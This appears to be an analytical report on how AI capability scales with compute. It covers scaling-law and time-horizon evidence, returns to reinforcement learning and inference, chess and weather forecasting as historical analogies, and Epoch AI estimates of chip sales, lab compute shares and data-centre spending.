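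Ord also argues that better algorithms don't improve the returns to compute, because they only divide the compute needed by a constant. Newer experiments cast some doubt on this. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) tested a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The standard optimiser needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the new one's advantage grew with scale. An advantage that grows with scale improves the returns to compute as well as reducing the compute needed, although their largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also allows returns to differ between architectures, by fitting a separate scaling exponent to each.

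### Compute and the capability index

A lower loss is useful only if the model also does better at real tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

Fogelson and colleagues link loss to test scores with a simple argument. If an answer has T tokens and the reducible loss per token is L, the chance of getting every token right is about e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate is close to LT, so halving the loss roughly halves the error rate. Each halving takes the same multiple of compute, so the number of halvings rises with the logarithm of compute. The argument treats tokens as independent and assumes that a single wrong token makes the answer wrong, so it explains the shape of the returns better than their size.

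Epoch AI's capability index has the same shape. Epoch estimates models' capability and tests' difficulty together, using a form of item response theory, a method from educational testing. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the tests cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

Ho and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.18 for the first generation of Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, using four models from each generation. They could not explain the low value for Llama 3.1 and trusted it less. At the average slope of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units.

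GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on this scale. With algorithms fixed, closing that gap would take about 500 times as much compute at the average slope, 190 times at the Llama 2 slope and 6,300 times at the Llama 3.1 slope. The wide range across only three families is a good reason not to rely on any one of them.

The slope can also be converted to points on the published index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on that index and 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit is worth about 24 points. A doubling of training compute then adds a little under 3 points, and a fivefold increase adds 6.4 (4.6 to 7.7 across the three slopes). The index has recently risen by 14 points a year. On these slopes, growth in training compute would directly account for at most about half of that rise, and the rest would come from better methods and other uses of compute.

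### Time horizons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

The most direct evidence on time horizons comes from Whitfill and colleagues. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because both families include models of several sizes, with little difference in algorithms or data quality between them. They then fitted

ln(horizon) = constant + β × ln(training compute),

with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark but the same β for all of them. The constants allow one family to be better than another at equal compute. The test is whether a single slope fits everywhere.

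The shared slope fits fairly well. Across 30 data points, it explains 90.6% of the variation that the constants leave unexplained (R² = 0.906). The rest comes from differences in slope between families and benchmarks and from scatter around the lines. The largest models fall somewhat below the line.

Part of this flattening may come from Meta's decision to train all the Llama 3.1 models on the same body of text, so that the extra compute went only into parameters. If every model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula predicts that each doubling of compute lowers the reducible loss by about 14% between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but by only about 10% between 70 and 405 billion. The gains shrink because the formula's data term stays the same size and makes up a growing share of the reducible loss.

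Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, and then the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best split between parameters and training data. With this corrected compute, R² rises to 0.949 and the elasticity is 0.454. At that elasticity, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, which is enough to roughly double the horizon.

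Some flattening remains after the correction. A curve whose slope can decline as compute grows fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and its slope does decline in the best fit. This is weak evidence, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, because an extra adjustable parameter nearly always improves a fit. If the elasticity does fall at larger scales, a compute slowdown would delay long time horizons by more than their main forecast implies.

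The results of Ho and colleagues provide a rough check. In their data, the logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability. Multiplying 3.69 by the slopes above gives an elasticity of 0.44 for Llama 3.1, close to 0.454, but 0.66 and 0.74 for the two older generations. The close match provides only limited support because both studies include Llama 3.1 and rely heavily on benchmark scores.

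Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. They had direct measurements for Llama, but these were less careful than METR's usual evaluations. Each of the 30 points combines a model and a benchmark, so the points represent fewer than 30 training runs. A mistake about one large model could affect several points at the top of the range, where the flattening appears.

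The compute in the sample spans about four orders of magnitude, but both families date from 2024 and are well below today's frontier. Applying the elasticity to current models assumes that the trend continues in a range where nobody has published a comparable test. The design also holds data quality fixed. Frontier developers use some of their compute to filter text and generate new training data, so their returns to compute may be higher than 0.454. They could also be lower if the supply of good data doesn't keep up with larger training runs.

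### Reinforcement learning

The measurements so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that RL gives much lower returns than pretraining.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used for answering. Each covers about a hundredfold range of compute. More compute for answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000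 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, or about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it combines results from different systems and tests.

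Scaling up RL has nevertheless required little extra compute, because developers started with so little RL. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute and raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded in October 2025 that gains from RL for little extra compute were nearly over.

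Capability progress has not slowed since then. Epoch AI's index rose by 12.5 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, slightly faster than its recent average rate. Ord's estimate of the returns to RL could still be right, since total compute kept growing and methods improved, but the rise suggests that those returns are a poor guide to overall progress over a year or so.

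Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In one published experiment, an improved method gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

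Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 adds little evidence for his rule. He notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two tests, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training. But OpenAI has not published how much RL training GPT-5 had, so the tenfold increase is an assumption and the comparison does not test the rule.

The largest systematic experiment is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It fits S-shaped curves to performance as RL compute grows. The middle of such a curve looks like the nearly straight lines in OpenAI's charts, and the top flattens. Because performance is scored as a percentage, a plateau may reflect the limit of the test instead of the method. Lu notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formula for returns to RL or inference, as they have for pretraining.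 Ord's estimate is therefore a reason to expect lower returns than from pretraining, but weak evidence for any particular exponent.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord clarified that he considers all forms of compute scaling, including pretraining, inefficient by most standard measures. He also thinks the exponential growth in compute may be hiding basic weaknesses in how models learn.

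### Inference compute

Inference compute gives better returns than RL compute on the same tests. Ord finds that using about 100 times as much inference compute often raises a reasoning model's score from 20% to 80%, both for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for OpenAI's models, though some models' scores level off earlier on some tests.

One way to use more inference compute is to let a model try a problem many times and have a checker pick out a correct answer. Fogelson and colleagues report that the success rate after n attempts often follows

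ln(success rate) = a × n^b,

with a and b both negative. For example, with a = −1.6 and b = −0.4, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, 100 attempts succeed 78% of the time and 10,000 attempts 96%. The second hundredfold increase gains much less than the first. This partly reflects the ceiling of 100%, but Fogelson and colleagues note that returns to inference compute also diminish sharply on METR's time horizon, which has no ceiling.

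A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from their ability to use much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example.

Epoch AI answers that this burden is large only at first, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI adds that the trend may partly reflect smaller models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

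Falling costs make existing capabilities cheaper to use but don't make the next one easier to reach through extra inference. They do free up chips, which matters more when new ones are hard to get. With the same chips and efficiency, a company that ran its models 30 times longer on every question could answer only a thirtieth as many, unless it took compute from training and experiments.

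## Evidence from chess, weather forecasting and earlier predictions of a slowdown

Comparisons within families of language models measure how much extra compute improves performance, but all those models come from years of rapid compute growth. Chess programs and weather forecasts both have longer records, which include performance after the computers stopped improving at their old pace or their owners stopped spending more on them. In 2018 and 2022, forecasters also predicted that the rapid growth of AI compute would end, and enough time has passed to check those predictions.

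### Compute and performance in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure | Change per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
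| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather | error of three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | share of exploratory wells that find oil or gas | +43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A chess program's rating rises with the logarithm of its compute, so its odds against a fixed opponent rise as a power of compute, roughly the 0.6 power.

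The fitted lines probably overstate the contribution of compute, because anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as algorithms or satellites, would fit almost as well. The US weather agency, NOAA, cut the error of its three-day forecasts from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Computing power grew 51% a year over those 45 years, or about eight orders of magnitude in total. The fitted slope implies that this growth reduced the error by 2.7°F, nearly the whole improvement. In chess, the fitted line implies that compute produced 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in an average year.

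Thompson and colleagues base their case for causation on tests by engineers. NOAA, for example, can let a forecast run for twice as long to learn whether a computer twice as fast would help. Such tests show that compute improves forecasts, but they don't separate its contribution to the long-run trend from that of other improvements over the same period. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the effect of the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

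The results for protein folding and oil are weaker. The protein folding result is based on five models. The oil result covers one company, BP, and depends on an estimate that drilling success at constant compute falls by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites run out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. Taken literally, the estimates imply that this growth added about 230 percentage points to the success rate, while the loss of easy sites reduced it by about 290. Two such large and opposite effects are very hard to estimate separately.

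### Weather forecasts after supercomputers slowed

The performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers grew about 80% a year until June 2013 and about 40% a year afterwards. Data Center Knowledge reported these figures from Erich Strohmaier, who helps compile the TOP500 list. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* reports that the speed of the single fastest machine doubled only every 2.3 years, or grew about 35% a year, over about a decade.

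Strohmaier attributes the slowdown to a change in chips. Smaller transistors had long allowed chipmakers to raise clock speeds without using more power, but this ended between 2005 and 2007, when leaking current made chips overheat. The Next Platform (2019) gives his explanation for why growth in the list's total did not slow until 2013. The slowest machines on the list, mostly commercial, fell behind their old trend in 2008. Public laboratories have fairly stable budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought larger machines, which hid the slowdown in the total for five years.

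If returns are logarithmic, a drop in the growth of computing power from 80% to 40% a year should cut the yearly gain from computing to 57% of its old size (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 1.8). After ten years of slower growth, a computer would be about a twelfth as fast as it would otherwise have been. At the slope Thompson and colleagues found, this would make the error of a three-day temperature forecast about 0.36°F larger than it would have been with faster growth, a difference of roughly an eighth of the 2017 error.

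Weather forecasts kept improving. In *Forecast performance in 2020*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, reported that its forecasts were still on an upward trend. ECMWF (2025) found a substantial gain from the centre's 2023 upgrade and clear improvements from another in November 2024. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes one of the centre's most significant improvements in medium-range forecasts, which followed further upgrades.

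Part of this progress came from methods and data. *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) attributes the centre's earlier gains to better models, more observations, and better data assimilation, which combines observations with a model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. The centre's main model divided the atmosphere into cells 9 km wide in both 2016 and 2020, so finer resolution cannot explain the gains between those years.

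More computing power mattered too. In 2023 the centre doubled the resolution of its ensemble (a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions) from 18 km to 9 km. Thompson and colleagues give a rule of thumb that doubling resolution takes about eight times as much computation.

Forecasts from machine-learning models trained on past weather explain little of the improvement up to 2024. According to its autumn newsletter, ECMWF put its machine-learned ensemble into regular operation only in 2025. ECMWF credits that year's large gain to upgrades of its physics-based system.

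Forecast scores may be too noisy to show a moderate slowdown. Seven-day forecasts have gained about one day per decade over the long run, according to O'Reilly and colleagues, so a seven-day forecast is now about as good as a six-day forecast was ten years ago. If computing produced half of that gain and its contribution fell to 57% of its earlier level, progress would slow to about 0.8 days per decade. ECMWF once investigated an apparent pause in the improvement of its main forecast, even though its tests showed that each new version was better. It noted that scores also depend on how predictable the atmosphere is at the time and on the measure used.

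The slowdown in weather computing may also have been smaller than the TOP500 figures imply. NOAA's computing power had grown by about 51% a year over the long run, and a fall from 51% to 40% would reduce the gain from computing by less than a fifth. In either case, compute kept growing exponentially. Flat spending on AI would be a much sharper change, cutting the contribution of compute to about a quarter in the earlier example. The weather record is therefore good evidence that progress can continue through a mild slowdown, but it provides little evidence about a severe one.

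### Chess on ordinary computers

Chess is closer to a case of flat spending. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers running leading chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and won the second match. Costs then fell, but the programs kept improving. Kasparov's rating was about 2850, and by 2021 the best program, Stockfish, had reached 3547. That is a gain of about 29 points a year, compared with an average of 37.6 from 1957 to 2019. The 29-point figure is rough because human and computer ratings do not share an exact scale.

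Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, separated the contributions of hardware and software by testing Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer examined about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, an eightfold gain. The older program needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Hardware therefore contributed three doublings and software five, making software responsible for 63% of the total. On fixed hardware, better software had the same effect as making the computer about 1.5 times as fast each year.

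Hippke's own estimate of the software share is 50% to 70%. The range comes from uncertainty about the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on a list that includes many programs but 631 in the Stockfish team's tests, where the program mostly faces its own earlier versions. He tested only fast games, so the split could differ at slower speeds.

The balance also depends on which computer runs the test. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke found that Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994, so better algorithms had reduced the compute needed by two to three orders of magnitude. The advantage shrank on even slower machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano suggests that this is because some software progress consists of adapting programs to faster computers. That part of the progress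 would fade if hardware stopped improving.

A 2022 study by Adamczewski reached nearly the opposite result from Hippke's. It found that hardware had been about twice as important as software in the history of computer chess, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). That paper also describes tests of programs for linear optimisation, which businesses use for planning and scheduling. Hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about ninefold for the simplest class of problems and fiftyfold for a harder one.

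In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that software gains in six fields were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. These comparisons suggest that software often contributes about as much as hardware, but researchers tend to study problems where algorithms have improved. A survey by Sherry and Thompson, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, found little or no improvement in about half of all algorithm families.

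Chess software is still improving. The Stockfish team reported in 2024 that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. Version 18 added up to 46 points and version 19, in 2026, up to 44 more. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts rating gains into gains in efficiency with the formula

efficiency gain = e^(rating gain ÷ 143).

The 90 points from the last two versions are then worth a computer 1.9 times as fast.

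But these comparisons fix only the hardware that the chess program plays on. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes with computing time from volunteers. The program's largest jump in playing strength, in 2020, came from adding a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the developers trained the latest version on hundreds of billions of positions. Chess therefore doesn't show that software would keep improving if the compute for research also stopped growing.

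Other differences limit the comparison with AI. Chess programs use most of their compute while playing, so that compute is more like inference compute than training compute. The rules of chess never change, and developers can easily test an idea by playing thousands of games. There was also little reason to pay for a larger machine once Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, whereas AI developers have no comparable final goal.

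### The predictions of 2018 and 2022

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used to train the largest AI systems had been doubling about every three and a half months. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how long this growth would remain affordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The compute used grew tenfold in slightly less than a year, while the price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

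Carey then chose two ceilings for a single experiment. The first was $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the second was $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output. The time left is

years = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold rise in cost.

By this estimate, a company could sustain the trend for 3.7 to 4.6 years, until 2022 or early 2023, and the US government could sustain it for about 5 to 6 years. Specialised chips that cut costs a further thousandfold could extend the trend to about ten years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic and told a congressional hearing that the trend would last five more years on existing technology.

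In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) used the rental price of Google's AI chips to project the cost of training AI models. If training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, one training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later. They also estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By the end of 2025, a single run would have needed all 35 million for three years.

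They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already, as in fact it had. The table extends their trend line from its value at the end of 2021 and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates for three leading models.

| Model | Release | Compute used (FLOP) | Old trend (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | about 6 times |
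| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | about 90 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁹ | about 1,000 times |

Both predictions were therefore right that the trend could not last, but it ended well before the budget ceilings took effect. Growth slowed from about elevenfold a year to between four- and fivefold, though the size of the slowdown depends partly on outliers such as AlphaGo Zero. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) reports that training compute rose 350 million-fold in 13 years, an average of about 4.5-fold a year.

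Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications than on larger models. Their main example was AlphaFold, a protein-folding system that they said had needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. But Thompson's group counted protein folding among the fields that depend on compute. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, yet Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier.

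At Epoch AI's estimated growth rates, longer training runs provided a factor of about 5.4 over those five years, and better chips another factor of about 7. The remaining factor of roughly 40 must have come mostly from spending more on chips for each run.

Chips improved faster than Lohn and Musser expected. Their main case had compute per dollar doubling every four years and their most optimistic case every two, but in Epoch AI's figures it doubles about every 21 months. They knew that chipmakers were gaining speed by using fewer digits per number, but thought this method was close to its practical limit. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) notes that lower precision has since helped AI systems pull far ahead of scientific supercomputers, which remain well below their old trend. Lohn and Musser also called coordinating many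 chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but it proved manageable. The largest system they described used 4,480 chips, while GPT-4 used about 24,000 in the year they published.

OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, about $50 billion for all uses, are more than twice what Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment. Carey based that limit on research budgets in 2018, and Lohn and Musser compared AI with publicly funded science. Those budgets don't grow when a larger computer attracts more customers. Oil exploration is the only one of the five fields above in which the computer's owner can directly sell more of its product as computing improves. Better models bring AI companies revenue and investment, which can raise the limit on their spending as they approach it.

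Because the trend was so rapid, errors in the assumed ceiling had little effect on the predicted dates. Lohn and Musser found that a tenfold error in the supply of chips would move their date by only a year. The cost of a frontier training run has since grown about 3.5-fold a year, so a tenfold error in a spending ceiling now moves the date by about 1.8 years.

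## Records of spending, chip supply and the leading companies' share

The forecasters of 2018 and 2022 had to guess how much money and how many chips AI developers could obtain. Both are now easier to estimate, because the largest buyers publish their spending and OpenAI has disclosed how much data-centre capacity it uses. All growth rates in the table are Epoch AI estimates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
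|---|---|---:|
| Training compute of the leading language models | since 2020 | 5 times |
| Computing power used by OpenAI | 2023 to 2025 | about 4 times |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| World stock of AI computing power | since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| New computing power sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Capital expenditure of five large cloud companies | since 2023 | 1.7 times |
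| Computing power per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49 times |

The last three rows are consistent. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, purchases of computing power should grow 2.53-fold a year. The match is partly luck, because capital expenditure also pays for buildings and for Amazon's other businesses.

Training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales, because leading developers have used a rising share of the world's chips and trained for longer. In 2025 the world's stock of chips tripled and OpenAI's computing power grew about a third faster, while training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the three rates gives 3 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 5.6, which is within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6 for growth in training compute. The calculation is rough because the rates cover different periods.

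Once both of those gains run out, training compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of compute, perhaps 2.5- to 3-fold a year. If returns to compute are logarithmic, its growth would then contribute 32% to 43% less to progress, even if the chip industry kept up its present pace.

### From chip sales to H100-equivalents

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the AI computing revenue the company reports each quarter. It splits that revenue between chip models, using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

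Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Prices are a weak point in estimating chip sales from revenue. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million by October 2025, excluding China, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, the model gives 2.5 million and Huang gave 3 million.

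These errors have little effect on growth rates if they stay about the same size over time. Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly extend about 1.5-fold on either side of the central estimate. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a 1.5-fold error equals a little over five months of growth.

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

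### Chip sales since the surge of 2023

Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after.

When growth in sales slows, growth in the world's stock of computing capacity slows with a delay. Suppose the stock triples in one year, as it did in 2025, and sales then grow 2.5-fold a year. The stock grows 2.67-fold the next year and 2.56-fold the year after, and its annual growth approaches 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That is about what one would expect from the end of the 2023 surge, so it isn't evidence of a second slowdown.

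Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence is not statistically significant. The timing of new chip releases makes growth over short periods hard to interpret. Computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips became the bulk of new spending. By July 2026 Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, but shipments of Google's chips were already rising. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

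### The leading companies' share

OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at that point. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller developers.

A leading company's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply if the company takes over existing capacity that others would have used. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

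Josh You gives a simple example of how long this can last. Two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ.

The leading companies' share of the world's chips would reach 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five (rounded to about 80% in the source). They would have every chip in the world after 5.6 years.

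The date is sensitive to how fast the world's stock of chips grows. At the more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the two companies would run out of chips to take after 3.7 years, in the second half of 2029. If everyone else kept half of the world's compute, they would reach that limit after 2.1 years, in early 2028. Competition among the leaders would also make them reach it sooner. Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceX add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's stock if 16 million were working and 51% if 12 million were.

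The example could also be too pessimistic. It assumes that a gap in growth rates will continue, but that gap is estimated from about two years of data, mostly from OpenAI, and may narrow before the chips run out. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold. It is also becoming more expensive to outbid other users for chips, since rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

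Once the leading companies' share of compute stops rising, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the industry's total also quadruples. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, world spending on compute would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Starting at $1 trillion, it would pass $7 trillion in two years and be close to the world's economic output in five. Josh You concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. He does not expect AI progress to come to a halt without that acceleration.

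### The limit on training duration

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Since 2020, the share has been closer to a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI's nine-month limit on run length is due to the older chips and methods that a long run starts with. The same formula gives how much a developer loses when a run is longer or shorter than the best length. The table compares runs that must finish on the same date.

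| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the best possible | Chip time, compared with the best length |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 67% | 0.35 times |
| 6 months | 94% | 0.7 times |
| 8.6 months (best) | 100% | 1 |
| 12 months | 94% | 1.4 times |
| 24 months | 46% | 2.8 times |

A two-year run would use almost three times as much chip time as a run of the best length, 8.6 months, and produce a result less than half as good. Extending a run from six months to 8.6 improves the result by only about 6% but uses 43% more chip time, so a developer with other uses for its chips would probably stop well short of nine months.

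The best length for a training run depends on how fast everything else improves. It would be about six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year, about a year if they improved twofold, and about 17 months if chips and algorithms together improved only twofold a year. Developers could therefore respond to a general slowdown by training for longer, which would provide one more temporary boost.

Epoch AI assumes that companies can enlarge a training run partway through by adding newly bought chips, so a growing budget gives them no extra reason to delay starting. They could also spread a run across several sites.

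### Spending as a share of output

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about 70% a year and would total $770 billion in 2026 if that trend continued. In May 2026 Josh You expected global AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of world GDP and 3% of US GDP.

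This is large compared with most earlier investment booms. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that spending on telecom networks peaked at 1.2% of US GDP in 2000, and housing at 6.6% in 2005. Understanding AI (2025) cites an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that railway investment reached about 6% of the US economy in the 1880s.

The figure of 3% compares worldwide spending with the output of one country. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* measures investment in data centres, computers and networking inside the United States alone, which had doubled to 1.4% of GDP by the first quarter of 2026. It counts only the computer purchases above their earlier trend, to leave out ordinary office equipment. By this measure, the AI boom is only slightly larger than the telecom boom was at its peak.

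The next table shows what would happen if spending kept growing 70% a year from $1 trillion at the end of 2026. It assumes that the US and world economies grow 5% a year, including inflation, and takes "almost 1%" of world product as 0.9%.

| Time from the end of 2026 | Yearly spending | Share of US GDP | Share of world product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | $1 trillion | 3% | 0.9% |
| 2 years | $2.9 trillion | 8% | 2.4% |
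| 5 years | $14 trillion | 33% | 10% |
| 10 years | $202 trillion | 371% | 111% |

If AI spending kept growing at the present rate, it would pass the railway peak after about a year and a half, or about three years from early 2026 on the narrower measure. Two more years of this growth would therefore be extraordinary but have a rough precedent, while five would bring spending to a third of US output, or a tenth of the world's. Ten more years would be impossible without a transformed economy, because AI would need about 70% of world output even if economic growth doubled to 10% a year.

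AI spending may also be harder to sustain than railway spending at the same share of GDP, because chips need replacing much sooner than track. About 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years.

Financial analysts don't expect spending to keep growing 70% a year for even two more years. Slok reports a consensus that the large cloud companies will spend roughly 3% of US GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. investingLive (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects four companies to invest more than $5 trillion by the end of the decade. If they spend about $730 billion in 2026 and the total is close to $5 trillion, they would average a little over $1 trillion a year over the next four years. Growth of 70% a year would bring the five-year total to nearly $14 trillion.

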